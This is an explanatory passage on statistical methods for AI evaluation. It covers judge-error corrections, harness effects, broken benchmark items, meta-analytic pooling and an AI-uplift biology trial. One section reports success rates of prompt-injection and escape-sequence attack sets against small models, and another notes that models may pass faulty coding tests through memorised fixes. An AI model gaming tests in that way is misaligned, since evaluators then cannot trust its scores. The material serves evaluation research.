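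A judge can also miss most of the faults it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checks conversations with transaction agents and catches about a fifth of the known types of fault. Even if such a judge reports no faults, the true fault rate could be almost anything, and only human checks can bound it.

Some analysts prefer to compute the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws both the papers under study and the judge's sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times, applying the correction each time. The resulting interval includes the uncertainty about the judge and accounts for grouped items. The method still assumes that the judge has the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs of review comments it compared.

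### Using a judge to sharpen human labels

If people label 200 randomly chosen answers, those labels can estimate the pass rate without a judge. The standard error is √(0.571 × 0.429/200), or 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 points for the corrected judge. A developer who uses the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore gets a less precise pass rate than one who ignores the judge's grades and uses the labels directly.

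Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the true rate on the labelled answers. Of 200 randomly chosen labelled answers, about 114 would be right and 86 wrong. The judge would pass about 17 of the wrong answers and fail about 11 of the right ones, so it would pass 6 too many, or 3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 60% pass rate on the large set gives an estimate of 57%.

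A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

θ = Y + λ(p_large − p_labelled)

Y is the pass rate according to the human labels, and the other two terms are the judge's pass rates on the large set and on the labelled answers. If the judge passes fewer of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the formula raises the human estimate to allow for that. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The variance is smallest here when λ is 0.60. Variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these results for the example:

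| Method, with 200 random human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| PPI | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, PPI corrects for a judge's errors with less variance than the Rogan–Gladen method does, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

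N_eff = N_lab / ( 1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N) )

In the example, ρ² is 0.5, N_lab is 200 and N, the total number of answers, is 1,200. With the judge's grades, the 200 human labels give as much precision as 343 would alone. More grading by this judge could not raise that number above 400. That ceiling may be hard to raise for the most capable models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, debiasing can at best halve the number of human labels required.

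Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, PPI needs the labelled answers to resemble the graded ones in every way that affects the judge's average excess, including how many of them are right. If the 200 labels came from a harder batch with a true pass rate of 40%, the judge's excess there would be 8 points. PPI would put the pass rate at 52%, and PPI++, which gives the labels more weight, would put it at about 47%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 57.1%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since developers often collect human labels once and reuse them on later data.

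### How the corrections perform on real judgments

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, used a random tenth of the votes as human labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. In some cases, the 90% intervals around the raw judge scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

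The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points under the usual formula, so the judges added nothing to PPI++. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Lee and colleagues similarly found, on other Arena comparisons, that none of seven judges was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both. GPT-4.1-mini met their condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Arena may be especially hard because each vote is one person's preference, which even an excellent judge could not always predict.

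Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes useful at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each human label gives as much precision as roughly one and a half would without the judge. Below 0.2 there is almost no gain. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. The labels must be a random sample, and developers must not use the same ones to tune the judge's prompt, or they will underestimate its errors. Hiding the judge's verdict from the human labellers also helps. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form did not hide it.

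Many researchers skip these corrections when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference. On rating scales, raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level usually called "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with a consistent bias and little random error agrees well with people on most items, but the low noise makes its bias look statistically significant.

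The worst failures come when a judge treats two models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
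| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Sharing one set of labels means assuming that these values are equal, and the correction divides the resulting error by J. A mismatch that moves the raw score by 2 points would move the corrected score by about 3 points if J is 0.7, and by 20 if J is 0.1.

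PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its interval still did not contain the true gap. With a second judge, the estimate was almost the same, at 13.7 points. PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled answers when the judge is poor, so an unlucky sample of those answers probably caused the miss.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A difference close to zero does not guarantee that a correction with shared labels will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the true gap was 0.3 points and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction with shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The safest way to measure a gain is to label a random sample of each model's answers and use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is worth keeping for cases where nobody can label the answers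 and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates carry over to them.

### Prompt wording and similar prompts

Evaluators cannot correct for the wording of a prompt in this way, because there is no true wording to compare with, but they can try several wordings and treat the differences in score as variance. If rewording the quiz's instructions moves the new model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of its 74% with one wording is √(1.4² + 2²), or 2.4 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce that only to 2.0, while asking the same questions in ten wordings would reduce it to 1.5. The uncertainty in a gain depends on how much rewording moves the gap between the models, which may be less than it moves either score. Wording also matters more on some tests than on others. In Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of MMLU, it mattered less than the choice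 of subjects.

A related problem is that test sets often contain many prompts that are near-copies of each other. The clustered standard error deals with this when the analyst knows which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian model that finds these groups. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose embeddings are close. The number of groups is unknown, so the model starts with a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts and gives more weight to group counts that better explain the results. All the prompts in a group share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The overall score is the unweighted average of the group rates.

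They tested it on four sets of security attacks, with 25 runs per prompt against two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Treating every prompt as independent had overstated the number of independent samples by between 1.3 and 5.6 times. Some of the resulting attack success rates were:

| Attack set and model | Plain average, usual interval | Clustered model |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape, Mamba | 31% (22 to 40) | 26% (24 to 28) |
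| ANSI escape, Pythia | 21% (13 to 28) | 24% (24 to 24) |
| English–French injection, Mamba | 41% (36 to 46) | 43% (39 to 46) |
| Repetition, Pythia | 70% (65 to 75) | 67% (64 to 69) |

On the ANSI escape attacks, the gap between the models fell from 10 points to 2. The averages change because every group now counts equally. If 80 of 100 prompts were copies of one attack that works 10% of the time, and the other 20 were separate attacks that each work half the time, the plain average would be 18% and the average over groups would be 48%. The right average depends on whether the user cares about prompts as they appear in the set or about distinct kinds of attack.

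The intervals are harder to accept. Fewer independent samples should normally mean wider intervals, but most of these are narrower. They cover only the uncertainty about success rates for the groups in this test set, which 25 runs per prompt estimate well. They don't account for which attacks the set happens to include. When Llewellyn and colleagues used groups labelled by people instead, the ANSI escape rate for Mamba was 20%, well outside the interval of 24% to 28%. The clustering does seem to reflect real similarities between prompts, since it cut the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. For a claim about new prompts, an analyst could use this model's groups to calculate the clustered standard error.

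### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 62.7% comes from its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

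The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. The table separates the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses' scores is 35.9 points at maximum effort on both and 80.5 points at low effort, so adding a constant can't convert one harness's scores into the other's. Evidence from another model doesn't make a general conversion look more likely. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its harness kept past reasoning and summarised old moves. Before the change, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest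 moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

Treating the harness as a source of variance also doesn't work when there are only two harnesses. Astra's average at maximum effort is about 81%, a score it got on neither harness, and a 95% interval based on two values would extend 228 points to each side. If there were a dozen harnesses that users might choose between, the variance would be meaningful and the formula from Hardy and colleagues would apply.

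ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI argues for settings like the Provider Adapter because they match how people use its products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what the product can do.

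Comparing models' scores from different harnesses can misstate the gap between them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points. TNW, a technology news site, had published the mismatched comparison itself.

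### Faulty items

An evaluation can also contain tasks whose grading is wrong for every model. SWE-bench Pro takes programming tasks from the history of real software projects and checks a model's code with automatic tests. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

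An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249, or 34.1%, as broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so more may be broken.

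Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions are vague or misleading, so models fail with reasonable code. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers most often chose this last fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

If 34.1% of tasks are faulty, a model with the top score of 80.3% passed between 70% and 100% of the sound ones. That range is far wider than the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points on 731 tasks. The model must also have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests may not explain all of those passes, since some models may have guessed the unstated details or seen the published solution in training.

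Dropping faulty tasks and rescoring the rest can introduce bias, depending on how auditors choose which tasks to inspect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an earlier audit of a related benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of those. Dropping them would raise scores but leave in the tasks that models pass because of weak tests. A fair audit therefore also needs a random sample of the tasks that models pass. After the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark altogether.

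Faulty items distort the gain between two models less than they distort each model's score, if they affect both models equally. Suppose 60 of the 200 problems in the running example's coding set are faulty. If both models fail all 60, their scores on the sound problems are 57% and 86%. If both pass all 60, the scores are 14% and 43%. The gain is 28.6 points either way. But if the new model passed 30 faulty problems that the old one failed, perhaps because it had memorized the published fixes, only 10 of the 40 extra problems it solved would be sound, and the gain would be 7 points. The overall scores are 40% and 60% in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the results for each problem.

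## Combining gains measured on different scales

The developer in the running example has measured gains of 4 points on the quiz, 20 on the coding set and 15 on the agent suite, and wants one figure for how much better the new model is. Even if all the items are sound and correctly graded, four standard calculations give different answers, and the most conservative result is consistent with the new model being worse on average. The answers differ because the calculations weight the evaluations differently, and because some treat the three as a sample from a larger set of possible evaluations.

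Most of these methods come from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, which is common in medicine. Here, an evaluation corresponds to a clinical trial, and the gain to the treatment effect. The gains need a common unit before they can be combined.

### Choosing a unit

| Evaluation | Percentage points | Log-odds | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
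| Coding set | 20 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Agent suite | 15 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

A gain in percentage points measures extra successes, which is useful to a company that will give the model 1,000 coding problems and wants to know how many more it will solve. Averaging these gains across evaluations assumes that an extra success is worth the same on each. A model also has fewer points to gain where its starting score is high. The old model could have gained at most 30 points on the quiz, but 70 on the agent suite.

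The log-odds of a success rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 50% to 54% is a gain of 0.16, and going from 95% to 99% is a gain of 1.65. Pooling log-odds gains assumes that the same improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the model's initial success rate. A gain of 0.69 doubles the odds, which takes a model from 70% to 82% or from 30% to 46%. The log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts often add 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures.

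The measured gain in the log-odds of average accuracy also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Suppose an improvement adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every item. If every item started at 50%, accuracy rises to 73% and the measured gain is 1. If half the items started at 10% and half at 90%, accuracy rises from 50% to about 60% and the measured gain is only 0.39. An agent suite where models nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others can therefore show a smaller gain than a quiz of uniform difficulty, even if the underlying improvement is identical. Latent scales, covered in the next section, are meant to correct for this by estimating difficulty as well as ability.

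A standardised difference divides the gain by a standard deviation. It also works for ratings and partial credit, which have no odds. The table uses the standard deviation of scores on individual items, but an analyst could instead use the standard deviation of scores among the models on a leaderboard. If that were 2 points on the quiz and 10 on the coding set, both gains would be 2 standard deviations. Adding a few very weak models to the leaderboard would then shrink both standardised gains, even though the old and new models had not changed.

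Log-odds seem the best unit for pooling right-or-wrong scores, as long as the analyst converts the result back to percentage points from a stated starting score. The conversion is needed because a log-odds gain of 0.5 means little to most readers.

Multiple-choice questions need some extra care, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/4, so

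k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers the quiz scores from 70% and 74% to 60% and 65.3%, and raises the log-odds gain from 0.199 to 0.228. The standard error rises in proportion, from 0.100 to 0.115, so the evidence for a gain is no stronger. The correction matters much more near chance, where a rise from 30% to 34% is a log-odds gain of 0.18 before the correction and 0.65 after it. The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time, and the formula will count some of those correct guesses as questions the model can answer. The calculations below use the uncorrected 0.199 because the correction is small here compared with the other uncertainties.

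Two gains in log-odds can measure different things. If raters prefer the new model's answers to the old model's 55% of the time, the log-odds of that win rate is 0.20, the same as the quiz gain. But the quiz gain reflects how many more questions the new model gets right, while the win rate reflects how consistently raters prefer its answers. A model whose answers were all slightly better could win every comparison, which is an infinite gain in log-odds, even if few users would notice the improvement. Raters may also prefer an answer for its tone or length. It is safer to pool win rates only with other win rates measured against the same opposing model and with the same kind of judge.

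### Four ways to pool the running example

For two independent sets of right-or-wrong scores, the standard error of a log-odds gain is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the numbers of items the new model got right and wrong, and c and d are the same for the old model. On the agent suite these are 18, 22, 12 and 28, and the standard error is 0.469. The formula is unpaired, so it needs only the published scores and the number of items.

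| Evaluation | Log-odds gain | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 0.199 | 0.100 | 77.9% | 45.5% |
| Coding set | 0.811 | 0.204 | 18.6% | 36.8% |
| Agent suite | 0.647 | 0.469 | 3.5% | 17.7% |

The pooled results are:

| Calculation | Pooled gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13 points | 5.2 to 20.8 |
| Common effect | 0.33 log-odds | 0.16 to 0.50 |
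| Random effects, DerSimonian–Laird | 0.50 log-odds | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 0.50 log-odds | −0.36 to 1.37 |

The plain average counts the three kinds of work equally, adding their gains in percentage points and dividing by three. Its standard error is √(2.0² + 4.9² + 10.7²)/3, or 4.0 points, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the 40 agent tasks. In log-odds, the plain average is 0.55, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.89. The interval accounts for variation among questions, problems and tasks of these kinds, but not for how the gain might differ on a fourth kind of evaluation.

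Few users divide their work equally between quizzes, coding and agent tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an operational profile, a concept from software engineering that describes how often users make each kind of request. If 70% of a company's requests resembled the quiz, 20% the coding set and 10% the agent suite, the weighted gain would be 8.3 points, with an interval of 4.3 to 12.3. A developer with a particular use in mind should probably report this kind of average, because its weights reflect that use rather than the statistical properties of the evaluations.

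The common-effect model assumes that the true log-odds gain is the same on every evaluation and that the measured gains differ only through sampling error. It weights each gain by 1/SE², which gives the most precise pooled estimate if the assumption holds. Cochran's Q tests the assumption using the weighted sum of the gains' squared distances from the pooled estimate. With three evaluations and one true gain, Q would average 2. Here it is 7.74, and sampling error alone would produce a value at least that high only about 2% of the time.

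If the assumption is wrong, the common-effect estimate is still a weighted average of the three gains, but the weights are hard to justify. The quiz gets 78% of the weight because its questions are easy to write and there are 1,000 of them. Measuring the quiz gain more precisely would make the problem worse. If the analyst used the paired results from the quiz, where the new model gained 90 questions and lost 50, the quiz's standard error would fall to 0.059, its weight would rise to 91%, and the pooled gain would drop from 0.33 to 0.25.

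A random-effects model allows the true gain to differ between evaluations. It treats the true gains as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the distribution's mean and its variance, τ². The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value. With k evaluations and common-effect weights w,

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

In the example, τ² is (7.74 − 2)/46.1, or 0.124. The new weights, 1/(SE² + τ²), are much more equal, because adding questions to the quiz can't make it represent other kinds of evaluation.

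The true gain has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation (τ) of 0.35, so it varies a lot between evaluations. If both figures were exactly right, the new model would be worse than the old one on about 8% of evaluations like these. The result also depends on the unit. The log-odds interval narrowly excludes zero, but the same calculation in percentage points gives an average gain of 12.0 points with an interval of −0.6 to 24.6, which includes zero.

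The Hartung–Knapp method keeps the random-effects average of 0.50 but calculates a new standard error from how far the gains lie from that average. With random-effects weights w, gains y and pooled gain μ, it is

√( Σw(y − μ)² / ((k − 1)Σw) )

The method then multiplies this by a critical value from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With three evaluations, the critical value is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.36 to 1.37.

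The wider interval comes entirely from that multiplier. The Hartung–Knapp standard error is smaller than the DerSimonian–Laird one, 0.20 against 0.25, because the gains lie closer to their average than the model implies. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a more conservative version that does not let the standard error fall below the DerSimonian–Laird value. This version would widen the interval to −0.56 to 1.57.

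Both random-effects methods estimate the average gain over a population of evaluations that these three came from. A claim like "the new model is generally more capable" is about this average. But developers don't choose evaluations at random, so this population is even more hypothetical than a population of questions.

### Coverage with few evaluations

The DerSimonian–Laird interval is calculated as if τ² were exactly 0.124, but three gains provide very little information about how much gains vary. A standard interval for τ² includes every value under which the observed spread would not be surprising. In the example, it runs from about 0.001 to 3.9. If τ² were at the lower end, the three true gains would be almost the same, and if it were at the upper end, the new model could easily be far better on one evaluation and far worse on the next.

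A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose all the evaluations are equally precise and the differences between their true gains are much larger than the sampling error. The DerSimonian–Laird interval is then the ordinary average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from only k gains. The t-distribution gives its actual coverage:

| Number of evaluations | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
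|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 92% |

Hartung–Knapp has exactly 95% coverage in this case. Real evaluations differ in size, as the quiz and the agent suite do, so neither result carries over exactly. In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) tested the two methods on studies of different sizes, including cases where one trial is much larger than the others, and concluded that Hartung–Knapp considerably outperforms DerSimonian–Laird.

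Later guidance mostly agrees. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that DerSimonian–Laird tends to underestimate τ² when there are fewer than about ten studies, and recommends Hartung–Knapp as the main method. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, are more guarded and describe Hartung–Knapp and similar methods as improvements in some situations. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* proposes two methods that, in simulations, gave shorter intervals than existing methods and coverage closer to the intended level. But three gains contain little information about τ², whichever method is used.

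*A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* points out that in small studies the standard errors are imprecise and may be correlated with the measured effects. The agent suite has this problem because its gain and standard error come from the same four counts. If the new model had done better, solving 36 of the 40 tasks instead of 18, the standard error would have risen from 0.47 to 0.63 and the suite's weight would have fallen.

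Predicting the gain on one new evaluation is harder than estimating the average gain because the interval has to account for τ² as well as the uncertainty in the average. The usual formula uses a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With three evaluations, that leaves one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. The interval for the example runs from −5.0 to 6.0, which covers almost any possible result.

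Some analysts would decline to pool results this different. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues that declining to pool doesn't solve the problem, since a reader who compares very different studies informally faces the same variation and may judge it more subjectively. The developer in the example could reasonably report all three gains with a plain or usage-weighted average, and describe the average as applying to these kinds of work. To claim that the new model is better on average across other evaluations, the developer would need support from the Hartung–Knapp interval, which doesn't provide it with three evaluations.

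### Partial pooling

Pooling can also improve the estimate for each evaluation. Partial pooling estimates the individual gains together with their average and draws each gain towards that average, with the noisiest gains moving furthest. In a random-effects model, each gain keeps a share τ²/(τ² + SE²) of its distance from the average. With τ² at 0.124, the results are:

| Evaluation | Measured gain | Share of distance kept | Partially pooled gain |
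|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 0.20 | 93% | 0.22 |
| Coding set | 0.81 | 75% | 0.73 |
| Agent suite | 0.65 | 36% | 0.56 |

The standard error for the agent suite falls from 0.47 to about 0.32 because the other two evaluations now count as evidence about agent tasks. This makes sense only if the analyst considers the three gains comparable. The calculation also treats τ² as known, which is too optimistic here.

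An analyst who has the counts or the results for each item can fit the whole structure in one Bayesian model and carry the uncertainty about τ² through to every estimate. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, note that the standard methods perform poorly with few studies and include models of this kind in their comparison. For AI evaluations, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed the HiBayES framework. Its software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

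Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start with one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. In slightly simplified form, their statistical model for domain j is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

ln( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = d_j

d_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The number of correct answers depends on a success rate p_j. The log-odds of that rate, d_j, varies around an overall average μ with standard deviation σ, the equivalent of τ. The Bayesian method places priors on μ and σ and estimates all the parameters together. It estimated accuracy at 47% on coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%).

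Averaging all 8,025 answers would give about 78%, because most of them are to reasoning questions. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. Luettgau and colleagues stress that their intervals are wider than the usual error bars, but they compare 95% intervals with bars of one standard error. The usual 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. With thousands of items, partial pooling barely changes the individual estimates, so its benefit is in the overall figure.

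Their second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding tests and two reasoning tests. It adds levels to the hierarchy, grouping tests within domains, domains within models, and models around an overall average. GPT-4o scored about 13 points higher on DS-1000, a coding test, and about 5 points higher on BoolQ, a reading test. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences, but the Bayesian model made it easier to see that the first was larger.

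In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. But an interval from ten tasks can be wide enough to contain almost any other, so two models can be classed as equivalent just because there is too little data to tell them apart. A better test of equivalence is whether the interval for the difference between the models lies within a margin chosen in advance.

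The more important choice is the prior on σ when there are only a few groups. Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability on values below 0.2. Their two domains differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of items can still pin down each domain's accuracy under such a prior, but two domains give little information with which to correct σ. The effect is easy to see if an analyst uses the same prior for τ in the running example, with a flat prior on the average gain:

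| Prior on τ | Average gain | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.09 to 1.14 |

Both rows use the same data. The narrower prior assumes that gains on different evaluations are similar, so the three results provide good evidence about the average under that prior. The wider prior makes no such assumption, and the interval includes zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize HiBayES for relying on non-informative priors, but a scale of 0.1 is quite informative when there are so few groups. They propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. That would suit the running example, since readers could see from the range that the conclusion depends on the prior.

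HiBayES is probably most useful for agent evaluations with repeated runs. Luettgau and colleagues' third example uses results from four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten runs per task and a total of 11,650 results. A model usually passed a task every time or failed it every time. The ordinary binomial model, which gives similar tasks similar success rates, can't easily represent this. A beta-binomial model can, because it draws a separate success rate for each task from a distribution with mean p and a parameter φ. A small φ pushes the rates towards 0 and 1. Two runs of the same task have a correlation of 1/(φ + 1). If φ were 1, ten runs on each of 40 tasks would contain about as much information as 73 independent results, not 400.

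The beta-binomial model predicted the GAIA results better than two binomial models did. It estimated that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues also cite the comparison of statistical models as evidence that reasoning effort matters. That evidence is less convincing because the best model both included reasoning effort and used a different distribution from the model without it. Comparing beta-binomial models with and without reasoning effort would have separated the effect of reasoning effort from that of the distribution.

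Researchers have started to use this approach to make practical decisions about evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests whether an evaluation can end early without changing its conclusions. For each setup, it compares the scores from all 2,000 trials with the scores from only the trials completed before a stopping rule would have ended the run. It then pools the differences across setups with a hierarchical random-effects model, which can settle cases that are too uncertain individually.

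### Gains from AI assistance

The same questions arise when researchers measure how much AI helps people. These studies are expensive and therefore rare, so estimates must rely heavily on pooling their results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five laboratory tasks related to producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to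 2.62.

That interval is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The individual tasks gave more information:

| Task | Difference in success rate (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
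| Molecular cloning | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Which task had the largest gain depends on the scale. Cell culture, where more than half of both groups succeeded, had the largest gain in percentage points and in log-odds (0.58, against 0.50 for RNA quantification). RNA quantification, where the success rates were about 7% and 10%, had the largest gain as a ratio. The difference in percentage points is the relevant measure for someone worried about how many more people could do a task. Quoting a ratio without the starting rate could easily overstate the risk.

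The pooling methods described earlier assume that studies are independent. They would not work here because the same people attempted all five tasks, and a participant with steady hands might do well on several. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian model with partial pooling across tasks and a separate skill level for each participant. Adding the skill levels greatly improved the model's predictions, while partial pooling improved them only slightly.

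Language models multiplied success on the three core tasks by an estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. The study's headline figure of 1.4 comes from this second estimate, which measures a different quantity from the main outcome. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates. They also take the upper limit to mean that the average benefit is probably no higher than about 2.6 times. That reading seems fair for these novices using mid-2025 models, but the five tasks are a small and deliberately chosen sample. The researchers also say that the results may not indicate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

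Counting only completed tasks also discards information about partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps, people with language models tended to get further in each task, and the probability of a benefit ranged from 81% to 96%. This makes it less likely that the models gave no help at all, though it does not show that more of these people would have finished.

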